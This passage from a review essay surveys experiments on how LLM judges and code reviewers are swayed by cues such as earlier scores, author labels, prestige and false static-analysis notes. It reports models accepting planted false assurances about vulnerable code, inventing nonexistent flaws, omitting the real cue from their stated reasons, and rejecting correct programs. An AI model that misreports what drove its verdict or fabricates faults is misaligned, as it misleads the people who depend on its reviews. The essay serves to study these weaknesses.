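Mistral 7B seems to have often picked whichever answer the question named. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 6 points lower when the question named a wrong answer instead of the right one. Within each model family, the larger models were less affected by which answer was named.

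In the last column, all nine models did better with a premise that favours a wrong answer than with the plain neutral question. This is odd, because such a premise should lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. Perhaps the premises, which point to details of the case, also helped the models find the relevant facts. Until someone explains the improvement, I wouldn't take this column as evidence that models resist false premises. When Kim and colleagues combined such a premise with a question that named a wrong answer, Mistral 7B's accuracy was only 35 percent.

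Kim and colleagues also calculated a strict score, which credits a case only if the model answers every version correctly. Every model scored zero on yes-or-no questions. This standard is very hard to meet because each case had at least 54 versions. Even a model that answered each version correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pass at most about 6 percent of cases. The ordinary scores were still poor, at 52 to 61 percent, where guessing would give 50. However, the models had to reply in a few words without reasoning first, and none was a leading commercial model.

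### An earlier score

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, came closest to testing a model version of the rejection notice. Eight LLM judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts included summaries, stories, code reviews and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. The judges saw each text under three conditions:

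- with no note
- with a note that it was a revision
- with a note that it was a revision, the number of the attempt and an earlier score

The researchers chose the earlier score at random from scores below 4, so the note always implied that a previous version had failed. The table compares results with and without the note. "Acceptance" is the share of scores at or above the pass mark.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (points) |
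|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

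Two of the most capable models shifted their judgments the most, whereas in the tests of wording the small models did worst. This may be partly because a model has to understand a note to draw a conclusion from it. But capability can't fully explain the result, since the smallest Llama shifted far more than the largest.

Kapetanovic and colleagues call the effect anchoring. If that is right, an earlier score of 1 should lower the new score more than an earlier score of 3.9 does. But on one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no note, 4.80 when told only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when given an earlier score, whatever that score was. The model seems to have reacted to being told of a failure rather than to the specific score. On a summary about relativity, though, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, as expected with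 anchoring. Two texts are too few to show which pattern is typical.

An ideal judge might lower its score a little, because it couldn't know the earlier score was random. But the note described the text as a revision, so the low score applied to a previous draft, and the judge could read the current one. A drop of 0.7 on a five-point scale looks excessive, although nobody knows the correct scores for these texts.

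In a second experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues did have the ground truth. They gave GPT-4.1 441 items from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns, each labeled by a person with one of three categories. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors without a note, but only 11.3 percent when it saw the older model's wrong label. For the other 219 items, the researchers supplied a wrong label, and accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these 219 items correctly without a note, and it switched 17 of the 167, or 10 percent, to the wrong label it saw.

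This is strong evidence that an earlier verdict can lead to errors as well as to lower scores. But every label in the test was wrong, and correct labels might have helped, as correct suggestions helped the medical trainees.

### Labels for the supposed author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, changed only the supposed author of a text. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics, then rated their agreement with each one. Each model rated every statement once with no author and nine times with different attributions, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a particular AI model, producing 192,000 ratings in total.

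Average agreement was above 90 percent for every combination of rater and writer when no author was named. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6 points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations. On the same topics, it fell by 14 points in Grok 2 and 3 points in OpenAI's o3-mini.

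In one example, DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85 percent agreement when the author was described as "a person", but 0 percent when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. DeepSeek had apparently rated whether the statement suited its author rather than whether it was right. That is a serious fault in a judge, but it is different from reading evidence in a biased way. DeepSeek also wasn't biased against Chinese authors in general, because the same label slightly raised its agreement with statements about the war in Gaza.

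DeepSeek mentioned the author in its explanation, which many judges don't do. *The Judge Who Never Admits* asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, to choose the better of two factual answers or two short stories and give a reason. It labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels and measured how much this changed how often the judge chose the first text.

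For stories, verdicts shifted by 71 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 16 for GPT-4o, always in favour of the newer date, and neither model's reasons ever included the date. Labels attributing the text to a human or a language model also shifted verdicts, by up to 45 points for Gemma 3 27B on stories. Those labels appeared in at most 2 percent of the judges' reasons.

A date is much less relevant to the quality of a story than to a factual answer, which could be outdated if it was written in 1950. Yet the average shift across all the labels was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18). This fits the prediction that cues matter more when the material is ambiguous, because the quality of a story is harder to judge.

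On factual answers, Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 57 percent of its reasons, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. It also mentioned labels giving the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons, but those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. A judge can therefore mention a label that had almost no effect on its choices.

### Prestigious universities and research papers

Several teams have tested whether an author's standing sways language models that review research papers. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as both editor and reviewer. They attributed each of ten articles from the journal *PNAS* to 40 invented authors at four real universities, two of high prestige (Harvard and Stanford) and two of low prestige (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus). They ran each combination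 of article, author and university 50 times, which gave 80,000 answers to each question.

The low-prestige universities lowered the model's quality scores by about 1.0 percent when it acted as editor and 0.6 percent when it acted as reviewer. They also raised the share of recommended rejections by half a percentage point, from an average of 6.7 percent, though this result was barely statistically significant. Human reviewers also treat a paper more favorably when it carries a prestigious name, but the effect on the model was much smaller than the gap between the Nobel laureate and the novice.

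That contrast doesn't show that models are fairer than people, since human reviewers in the large study of abstracts also responded only weakly to universities. *PNAS* had already published all ten articles, so few of them were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues didn't have human reviewers assess the same material, and they say they can't tell whether the model's bias is larger or smaller than that of human reviewers.

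They also report that naming any author lowered recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points compared with anonymous papers. This result is less certain than it seems from the large number of answers, because only 500 reviews per question were anonymous, and 1.7 percent of those is eight or nine reviews.

While preparing the ten articles, the researchers found that GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who had written six of them even after the names were removed, probably because earlier versions or press coverage were in its training data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this. Deleting the title page may therefore not hide a well-known author from a model.

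Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 machine-learning papers. When they changed only the author's university, the final score usually stayed the same. With GPT-4o mini and accepted papers, the stronger university got the higher score in 15 percent of comparisons and the weaker one in 6 percent, and the rest were ties. The author's record had a larger effect. In 20 to 50 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, an author with 100 publications at top venues got a higher score than one with none, and the reverse was rare. This fits the prediction that more credible cues have more influence.

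To detect preferences that tied scores could conceal, the researchers calculated an average score from the probability that a model gives to each possible score. If a model is 60 percent likely to give a 6 and 40 percent likely to give a 7, its final score is 6 but its average is 6.4. On these averages, Ministral 8B favoured the stronger university in 69 percent of comparisons and the weaker one in 27 percent, although more than nine in ten comparisons had tied on final scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this hidden bias. The lean is consistent, but it may be too small to matter except for papers close to the acceptance line, because an average of 6.41 counts as a win over 6.40.

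Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports no effect of prestige in two open models that reviewed 165 conference submissions. Qwen2.5-VL gave papers from high-prestige institutions an average of 7.44 out of 10 and papers from low-prestige ones 7.38. Pixtral Large gave them 7.13 and 7.08. But these differences, of 0.8 and 0.7 percent, are about the size that Howell and colleagues detected with far more reviews. I think the effect of a university's name on these models is probably real but tiny.

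Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, so the experiment could test for uneven scrutiny, which the human trial of rejection notices did not. The models were no more likely to find the errors when the authors came from obscure institutions. But they found only 12 percent of the errors overall, which left little room for a famous name to lower the rate. A one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper raised the rate to 22 percent.

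### Two experiments that are still missing

No published study appears to have given a model reviewer the same methods with positive or negative results, as Mahoney and Emerson did with people. Nor does anyone seem to have shown a model the same paper with and without a notice that a conference had rejected it. The low earlier scores in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues come closest to such a notice, but the texts were short and the scores were for previous drafts.

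The available evidence on whether models favor positive results is indirect. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, simulated several rounds of reviewing and revision, with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer in the updated version of the study. The model kept giving low scores to some human-written papers about risks, fairness and other limitations of AI, even after revisions that followed its advice. Human readers considered those papers valuable. The low scores could reflect a bias against unwelcome findings, but the papers also differed from the others in many ways besides their conclusions.

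Bao and colleagues gave 26 models the research puzzles from scientists' papers and asked for hypotheses. The scientists rarely predicted that an effect would be absent (0.8 percent of papers), and every model did so even less often. In 91 percent of the cases where the scientists had made such a prediction, no model did. Models that rarely predict null results might also undervalue them when reviewing, but this needs testing because proposing and judging are different tasks.

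### Leniency without any cue

Many models give generous reviews even when the prompt doesn't suggest a verdict. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) compared human and model scores for 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The models scored the same versions that the human reviewers had read.

| Reviewer | Papers later rejected | Papers later accepted | Difference |
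|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.65 | 5.18 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.41 | 7.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 7.86 | 7.95 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.03 | 8.00 | −0.03 |

GPT-5 was lenient but ranked the papers in roughly the same order as people did. Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout gave almost every paper an 8. Subtracting a few points from each of their scores would correct for leniency, but the scores would still barely distinguish one paper from another.

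Some models score papers no more generously than people do. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested newer models on 300 papers from the same conference. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human reviewers, with median scores of 4 for rejected papers and 6 for accepted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 6 and 8. On the papers chosen for talks, the conference's highest category, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were harsher than the human reviewers. The two studies also used different prompts, so the choice of model may not explain all of the difference between their results.

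*PRISM* (2026) examined the content of reviews and concluded that models apply much the same standard to good and bad papers. Human reviews of accepted and rejected papers differed, for instance in how many serious flaws they raised, but reviews from five automated systems barely differed. The comparison favored the human reviewers because their reviews had helped decide which papers the conference accepted.

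Leniency differs from a cue effect because it raises scores whatever the cue. If a judge gives the same paper an 8 with a famous author's name and an 8 with an unknown author's name, the scores may be far too high, but the name has not affected them. Comparing model scores with human scores therefore cannot reveal a cue effect.

A lenient model can appear biased toward papers written with AI help even if it treats them the same as other papers. Suppose human reviewers give weak papers a 3 and strong papers a 6, while the model gives every paper 6.5. If 80 percent of AI-aided papers are weak, compared with half of the others, the human average is 3.6 for AI-aided papers and 4.5 for the rest. The model then scores AI-aided papers 2.9 points higher than people do and the others only 2 points higher, so it appears to favour AI-aided papers by 0.9 points.

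Something similar may have happened at the real conferences whose records *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) analyses. Across all submissions, reviews written with AI help seemed to treat AI-aided papers relatively kindly. This pattern came largely from rejected papers and disappeared among accepted ones, as it would if the AI-aided reviews were simply lenient towards weak work. But only 133 of the 14,884 pairs of accepted papers and reviews from 2025 combined an AI-aided paper with an AI-aided review, so the analysis could have missed a modest preference.

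## Experiments on models that review code

Researchers can establish the correct verdict more easily for code than for manuscripts. When programmers fix a security flaw, the project's records usually keep the function from before and after the fix. Researchers can treat the old version as faulty and the new one as sound, although the two may differ by a single line. By counting how often a reviewer correctly flags the old versions and wrongly flags the new ones, they can tell whether a cue changed the reviewer's ability to distinguish faulty code from sound code or only its willingness to report a flaw.

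The labels are imperfect, because a repaired function may contain a second, unnoticed flaw. But they stay the same whatever cue the reviewer sees, so mistakes in them can't explain why verdicts differ between cues.

### Author, task and earlier verdict

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify C and C++ functions as safe or vulnerable. The 435 pairs of functions came from PrimeVul, a public collection of security flaws and their repairs. The models received each function once with a neutral request and again with various cues, which came in opposite pairs, one reassuring and one alarming. Each kind of cue had two wordings.

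- **Author.** The code came from a principal security engineer who used to work at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, or from a newly hired junior developer. The second wording contrasted a long-time contributor known for efficient code with a first-time contributor known for inefficient code.
- **Task.** The prompt pointed out that recognising safe code prevents unnecessary delays, or that missing vulnerable code can cause serious damage. The second wording asked the model to verify that the code followed security guidelines, or to identify violations of them.
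- **Earlier verdict.** An automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". In the second wording, the code had passed or not passed its security checks.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the hit rate was with the alarming cue than with the reassuring one, using the first wording of each. A negative number means the model found more flaws after the reassuring cue.

| Model | Author | Task | Earlier verdict |
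|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | +13 | +36 | +9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +18 | +35 | +41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 | +20 | +25 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +22 | +26 | +28 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +24 | +30 | −9 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | +21 | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +14 | +28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +20 | +4 |

Shahriar and colleagues compared the three kinds of cue by dividing the size of each gap by the model's neutral hit rate and averaging the results. This average susceptibility was 33.2 percent for the task cues (which they call framing), 23.5 percent for earlier verdicts (anchoring) and 18.4 percent for authors (the halo effect). The averages include tests on 970 Python and 1,242 Java functions, all vulnerable, which gave broadly similar results.

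The largest of these effects is also the hardest to call a bias. One statement about the task warns about false alarms, and the other warns about missed flaws. A sensible reviewer who hears that false alarms hold up the work should demand more evidence before flagging anything, so some reaction was reasonable, though the models may well have overreacted. Nearly all of the gap came from the warning about false alarms, which lowered the hit rate by 25 points on average. The warning about missed flaws left it about the same as under the neutral request.

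The models' reactions to cues about the author are harder to justify. On C and C++ code, the five open models reacted slightly more to the author's record of efficient or inefficient code (24 points on average) than to the author's security experience (18 points). An efficiency record is weak evidence of whether code is secure, so this counts against the prediction that more credible cues have more influence. The three commercial models hardly reacted to the efficiency record. Human code reviewers also respond to an author's seniority, according to *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026).

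The results fit the prediction about ambiguity better. Some flaws have a recognisable form, such as code that frees the same memory twice, while others, such as a possible division by zero, require the reviewer to follow values through the function. Author cues changed the hit rate by an average of 17 points for flaws that need such reasoning and 9 points for recognisable ones, and earlier verdicts changed it by 17 and 10 points. But statements about costs affected both kinds nearly equally.

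Other teams have found similar effects. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested six models and found a widespread effect that they first called confirmation bias and later a framing effect. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that comments vouching for the code made LLM judges rate it more favourably in five programming languages. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose the better of two pieces of code. Several cues made the judges more accurate when the cue favoured the better piece and less accurate when it favoured the worse one.

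### More willing to flag, but no better at it

In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, across 48 combinations of model and cue, each extra percentage point in the hit rate came with 0.99 extra points in the false alarm rate (95 percent interval 0.92 to 1.07). They compare the cues to a volume knob that makes a model flag more or less of everything.

Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), calculated from the published rates with the formulas given earlier, show the same thing. The table covers two models and the explicit earlier verdict.

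| Model | Earlier verdict | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | None | 52.2% | 49.4% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | "SAFE" | 28.3% | 23.0% | 0.16 | +0.66 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | "VULNERABLE" | 69.2% | 67.6% | 0.05 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 73.1% | 63.4% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "SAFE" | 61.1% | 51.3% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "VULNERABLE" | 89.2% | 83.7% | 0.26 | −1.11 |

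For both models, the criterion shifted substantially but sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. With about 435 functions of each kind, d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the small differences in that column could be sampling error.

The result is less impressive for LLaMA 3.3 than it looks, because the model's sensitivity was close to zero from the start. It was practically guessing, so no cue could have made it much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a better test, though not a strong one. At a d′ of 0.27, a reviewer shown one vulnerable function and one sound one would pick out the vulnerable one about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The same problem affects *precision*, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable. It stayed between 49 and 55 percent under all the author and earlier-verdict cues, but flagging functions at random would give about 50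 percent, because half the test set is vulnerable.

*Represented but misread* (2026) offers some support from outside code review. It tested language models on judgements about texts, using manipulations meant to change their willingness to give a particular answer. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models' answers had room to move both ways, while sensitivity did so in only three.

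Shahriar and colleagues give two reasons to think that the models' shift of criterion was not a sensible response to the cues, although such a shift can be. An alarming cue raised false alarms on repaired functions, which would not have happened if it had only made the models look harder. A reassuring cue made models pass flaws that they had caught without it, even though the flaws were still in the code.

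Neither argument rules out a reviewer who weighs the cue by Bayes' rule. Under the neutral request, a flag from Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 73.1/63.4, or about 1.15. A reviewer whose own evidence is this weak should follow the automated analysis almost every time if it believes the analysis is even moderately reliable. That would raise both hits and false alarms, as happened with the models.

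The stronger evidence of bias is in the reasons the models gave. GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe under the neutral request and with the junior developer's name, but flagged them when the security engineer was named as the author. It identified the real flaw in two of the nine, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five. In one case it described a memory problem that did not exist. A reviewer who had only given weight to the author's identity would have no reason to invent a flaw. However, the prompt limited each explanation to ten words, and nine cases are too few to show how common this is.

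### Models that seem immune or react backwards

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different verdicts on 27 vulnerable functions depending on the stated author. It flagged 12 of them only when the code was attributed to the junior developer and 15 only when it was attributed to the security engineer. These differences nearly cancel out, leaving a gap of less than one point, so the model looks almost unaffected by author cues overall. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the model has two opposite halo effects, which is possible, but some of the changed verdicts may be due to chance.

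Naming an author made Claude more likely to flag code, and this effect was clearer than the difference between the two authors. Claude flagged 73 percent of the vulnerable functions under the neutral request, which named no author, compared with 83 percent when the prompt named the engineer and 82 percent when it named the junior developer. False alarms rose by about 15 points in both cases. An experiment that compared only the two authors would have missed this effect.

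GPT 5.2 sometimes reacted in the opposite direction to the cue. It flagged 94 percent of the vulnerable functions when the security engineer was named as author, against 90 percent with either the neutral request or the junior developer. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the expert's name prompted a more careful analysis, but the invented flaws and a 4-point rise in false alarms make that doubtful. The reversal may not be real. When the researchers repeated the test three times on a smaller set, the interval for this gap included zero, and the gap changed direction at the model's least random setting.

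GPT 5.2's reaction to earlier verdicts is more reliable. When the prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE", the model's hit rate fell from 90 to 81 percent and its false alarm rate from 86 to 78 percent. The hit rate barely changed with a "SAFE" label or with the softer statement that the code had or hadn't passed its checks. Shahriar and colleagues propose that the model may treat a blunt label as suspect, but the experiment doesn't test that. Mistral Small 3 also moved against the explicit labels, but the softer statement shifted it 22 points in the usual direction. The effect of a cue on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, or even to the effect of milder wording on the same model.

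### Rejecting correct code

The PrimeVul pairs are so difficult that the models had little sensitivity to lose. Short programs with planted bugs avoid this problem. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked five models whether the program met its written requirement. With one prompt, the models only had to answer yes or no. With a second, they also had to explain any "no", and with a third, they had to correct the code as well.

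On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of the correct programs when it only had to give a verdict, 59 percent when it also had to explain any rejection, and 73 percent when it had to supply a fix too. Jin and Chen call this rejection of correct programs *overcorrection*. GPT-4o accepted 2 percent of the buggy programs with the first prompt and none with the others. Asking for a fix may hint that the program is faulty without stating it, just as the question "Is this paper flawed?" hints at flaws in the paper.

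Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less between the shortest and longest prompts. Its false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26 to 36 percent, and the share of buggy programs it caught rose from 97.6 to 99.4 percent. Its criterion moved from −0.67 to −1.07, and its d′ rose from 2.6 to 2.9. The increase in d′ comes from only three more buggy programs caught, so the main change was again a greater tendency to flag code, although this model could tell good code from bad.

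Jin and Chen also sorted the models' 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half were claims of a mistake in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would make the program fail. Another 14 percent relied on a requirement that the task had never stated. Few were complaints about style or speed. The models had judged the programs wrong and then described faults to support that judgment.

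Some of those faults were real, though. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six current models and checked the labels. The code released with the original study never ran the tests for its largest set of tasks, and 79 programs whose labels had passed an initial check turned out to contain defects. The original scoring would count a model's correct rejection of one of these programs as an error.

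With corrected labels, the newer models rejected 3.7 percent of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9 percent when they also had to explain and fix. They missed about 1 percent of buggy programs either way. These average rates give a d′ close to 4 in both cases, while c moves from −0.27 to −0.42. Overcorrection seems real but small in current models on short, familiar tasks. It may be larger on other code. Farrag describes a test on hardware designs in which twelve current models each rejected between 2 and 59 percent of correct modules.

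Some models tend to reject sound code, while many models give research papers generous scores. The difference may come from the task, because a reviewer looking for bugs has a reason to be strict.

### When the prompt asks for a clean verdict

A cue can seem more harmful than it is if the verdicts were already poor without it. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested two small open models on *code smells*, design problems that make a program harder to maintain without making it wrong. One example is "feature envy", where a piece of code depends more on another part of the program than on its own. The models rated how serious a given smell was, from "none" to "critical".

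All three cues were claims that the code was clean. One was that the user was completely confident of this, another that the code followed all the principles of good design, and the third that a static analysis tool (a program that inspects code without running it) had reported no warnings. The models changed 38 to 73 percent of their ratings, depending on the model, the smell and the cue. The claim about the tool generally had the largest effect, and neither model detected any cases of feature envy after reading it.

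These effects are very large, but each prompt also told the model to answer "none", so a model that did so may only have been following the instruction rather than misreading the code. No cue pushed the other way, so the study can't show whether the models would have followed an equally blunt instruction to find a code smell.

The flip rates also don't show how inaccurate the uncued ratings were. Qwen 2.5 Coder changed 73 percent of its ratings for feature envy and then rated every sample clean, so it must have reported the smell in 73 percent of the samples at first. Only about 18 percent of the samples in the study contained a smell. If that share holds for feature envy, at least three quarters of the flips corrected a false alarm, and the cue made the model more accurate overall even though it no longer detected any feature envy.

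### True and false notes about the same operation

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested cues in both directions that were specific enough for a model to check. They wrote a static analysis program that lists the risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array. For each operation, the program notes which checks always run before it and what the function fails to guarantee.

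Liu and Gao then falsified some of the notes. On vulnerable functions, they replaced the true concern with a false assurance that the missing check existed. For example, one note described line 12 as ensuring that a number was not negative, when the line only returned an error code. On repaired functions, they added a false warning that a working check was missing or gave no protection. A model could detect each falsehood by reading the function.

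The full study covers 916 pairs from PrimeVul, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as whether it reasons at length before answering. The main comparison is between the false notes and true notes about the same operations. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions: true notes | False assurance | Repaired functions: true notes | False alarm |
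|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's accuracy by 11 points. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for deepseek-v4-pro, but with only 29 functions the drop was not statistically significant. False alarms did not reduce accuracy for any of the four models, and two became significantly more accurate. True notes helped little. Showing deepseek-chat all of them improved its accuracy by 2 points compared with no notes, which could easily be chance.

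The figures for deepseek-chat show that a pure criterion shift can't produce this pattern. On vulnerable functions, the false assurance lowered its hit rate from 75 to 64 percent, equivalent to raising its cut-off by z(0.75) − z(0.64), or about 0.32. Under a pure criterion shift, an equally strong false alarm would lower the cut-off by the same amount. That would raise the share of repaired functions it flagged from about 33 percent, the rate with true notes, to about 45 percent. The share instead fell to 21 percent, so the false alarm made the model less likely to flag repaired code.

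Liu and Gao measure this with two shifts: the increase in "safe" answers on vulnerable functions when a model sees a false assurance instead of true notes, and the increase in "vulnerable" answers on repaired functions after a false alarm. The difference between the shifts is the *asymmetry*. A cue that changed only how readily a model flags code would move verdicts about equally in both directions, so the asymmetry would be near zero.

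The researchers devised the measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, which would normally be a reason for doubt, so they wrote down their prediction and planned analysis before testing seven more models. False assurances moved those models' verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 11 percentage points, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 6. The average asymmetry was 0.16, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.24, and it was positive for six of the seven models. Detection of real flaws fell significantly in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

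The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On a later set of functions, deepseek-chat lost only 6 points to false assurances, which was not significant. On the same set, qwen-plus lost 11, though it had seemed unaffected before. Across all the sets Liu and Gao tested them on, each model lost 8 points.

### Caution or misplaced trust?

Liu and Gao attribute the asymmetry to what the models check. When told that a particular line is missing something, the model goes to the line, finds the check and dismisses the alarm, but when assured that the work is already done, it moves on without checking. The written answers fit this account. Deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. Qwen-plus, which false assurances had not misled on those functions, disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms.

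A false assurance might be harder to refute than a false alarm, because the reviewer has to establish that a check appears nowhere instead of finding one that exists. To test this, Liu and Gao told deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms, so it could usually catch both when told to look. Difficulty still played some part. Among 57 pairs of functions, it refuted every false alarm in 48 of the repaired versions but every false assurance in only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

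The same test suggests that alarms may have backfired because models tend to reject them whether or not they are true. Deepseek-chat also "refuted" 45 percent of the true concerns, compared with 2 percent of the true assurances. A tendency to reject alarms and accept assurances would produce much the same asymmetry as checking alarms but not assurances. The false assurances also replaced true warnings, so part of the harm may come from losing those warnings. Even so, the criterion account can't explain why false alarms made models flag less.

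The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different cues and tasks. The cue "An automated analysis marked this code SAFE" gives a model no particular line to look at. Shahriar and colleagues asked for an immediate verdict with at most ten words of explanation, while Liu and Gao asked for step-by-step reasoning with line numbers. Without a specific claim to check or space to reason about it, a model can do little with a cue except become more or less willing to flag code.

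Two DeepSeek models illustrate the contrast. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, a "SAFE" label lowered DeepSeek V3.1's hit rate by 12 points and a "VULNERABLE" label raised it by 13, a nearly symmetrical effect. The deepseek-chat model tested by Liu and Gao, which was given specific notes and room to reason, accepted assurances that code was safe but resisted warnings that it was not. The criterion account therefore seems right for bare verdicts and author names, but wrong for claims that a model can check against the code. Neither account predicts GPT 5.2's resistance to a bare "VULNERABLE" label.

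Neither result is a clear case of confirmation bias. A reviewer who favoured the suggested hypothesis would respond to an alarm by looking for signs of a flaw, but the models mostly looked for the check that would disprove that hypothesis. Accepting an assurance without looking is closer to automation bias. It also resembles the behaviour of the digital forensic examiners who found the fewest traces when their information suggested that the suspect was innocent.

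One experiment could separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the task. Researchers would show the same models each function with a bare verdict and again with a specific claim, both with and without room to reason. If the asymmetry appeared only for specific claims with room to reason, the likely cause would be that the models check the claims. If it also appeared for bare verdicts without room to reason, a general distrust of alarms would explain it better.

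## Experiments in which models gather their own evidence

The models that reviewed code could read only their prompts, so those experiments could not show what evidence a model would have looked for. To observe a one-sided search, researchers must let the reviewer choose what to examine and must record those choices. Psychologists have done this since 1960 with a number puzzle, and researchers have now given versions of it to language models. In other experiments, researchers give a model evidence piece by piece and track how it revises its opinion, or they give an agent judge a database or a set of files to inspect.

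### Wason's number puzzle

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and Wason told them whether the set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, they could continue, for up to 45 minutes in total.

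The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students guessed a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tested it with sets like 8, 10, 12. Every such set also fits the real rule, so the answer was always yes. Trying 1, 2, 10 would have exposed the mistake, because a yes to that set contradicts the narrower rule.

Six students gave the right rule at their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one and one never announced a rule. For each reason a student wrote down, Wason took the set of numbers it accompanied and all later sets, and counted how many were incompatible or compatible with that reason. The ratio of incompatible to compatible sets averaged 1.79 for the six who were right the first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of those 22 had tried no incompatible sets.

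The ratio measures more than a willingness to look for contrary evidence. Wason compared early reasons with later sets, so a student who kept changing their mind would also have a high ratio. The successful students tried more sets before announcing a rule (8.0 on average, against 3.7), so patience may explain part of the difference. The students' behaviour after a wrong announcement is more informative. In over half of these cases, the next set they tried still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

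### When a positive test is the better one

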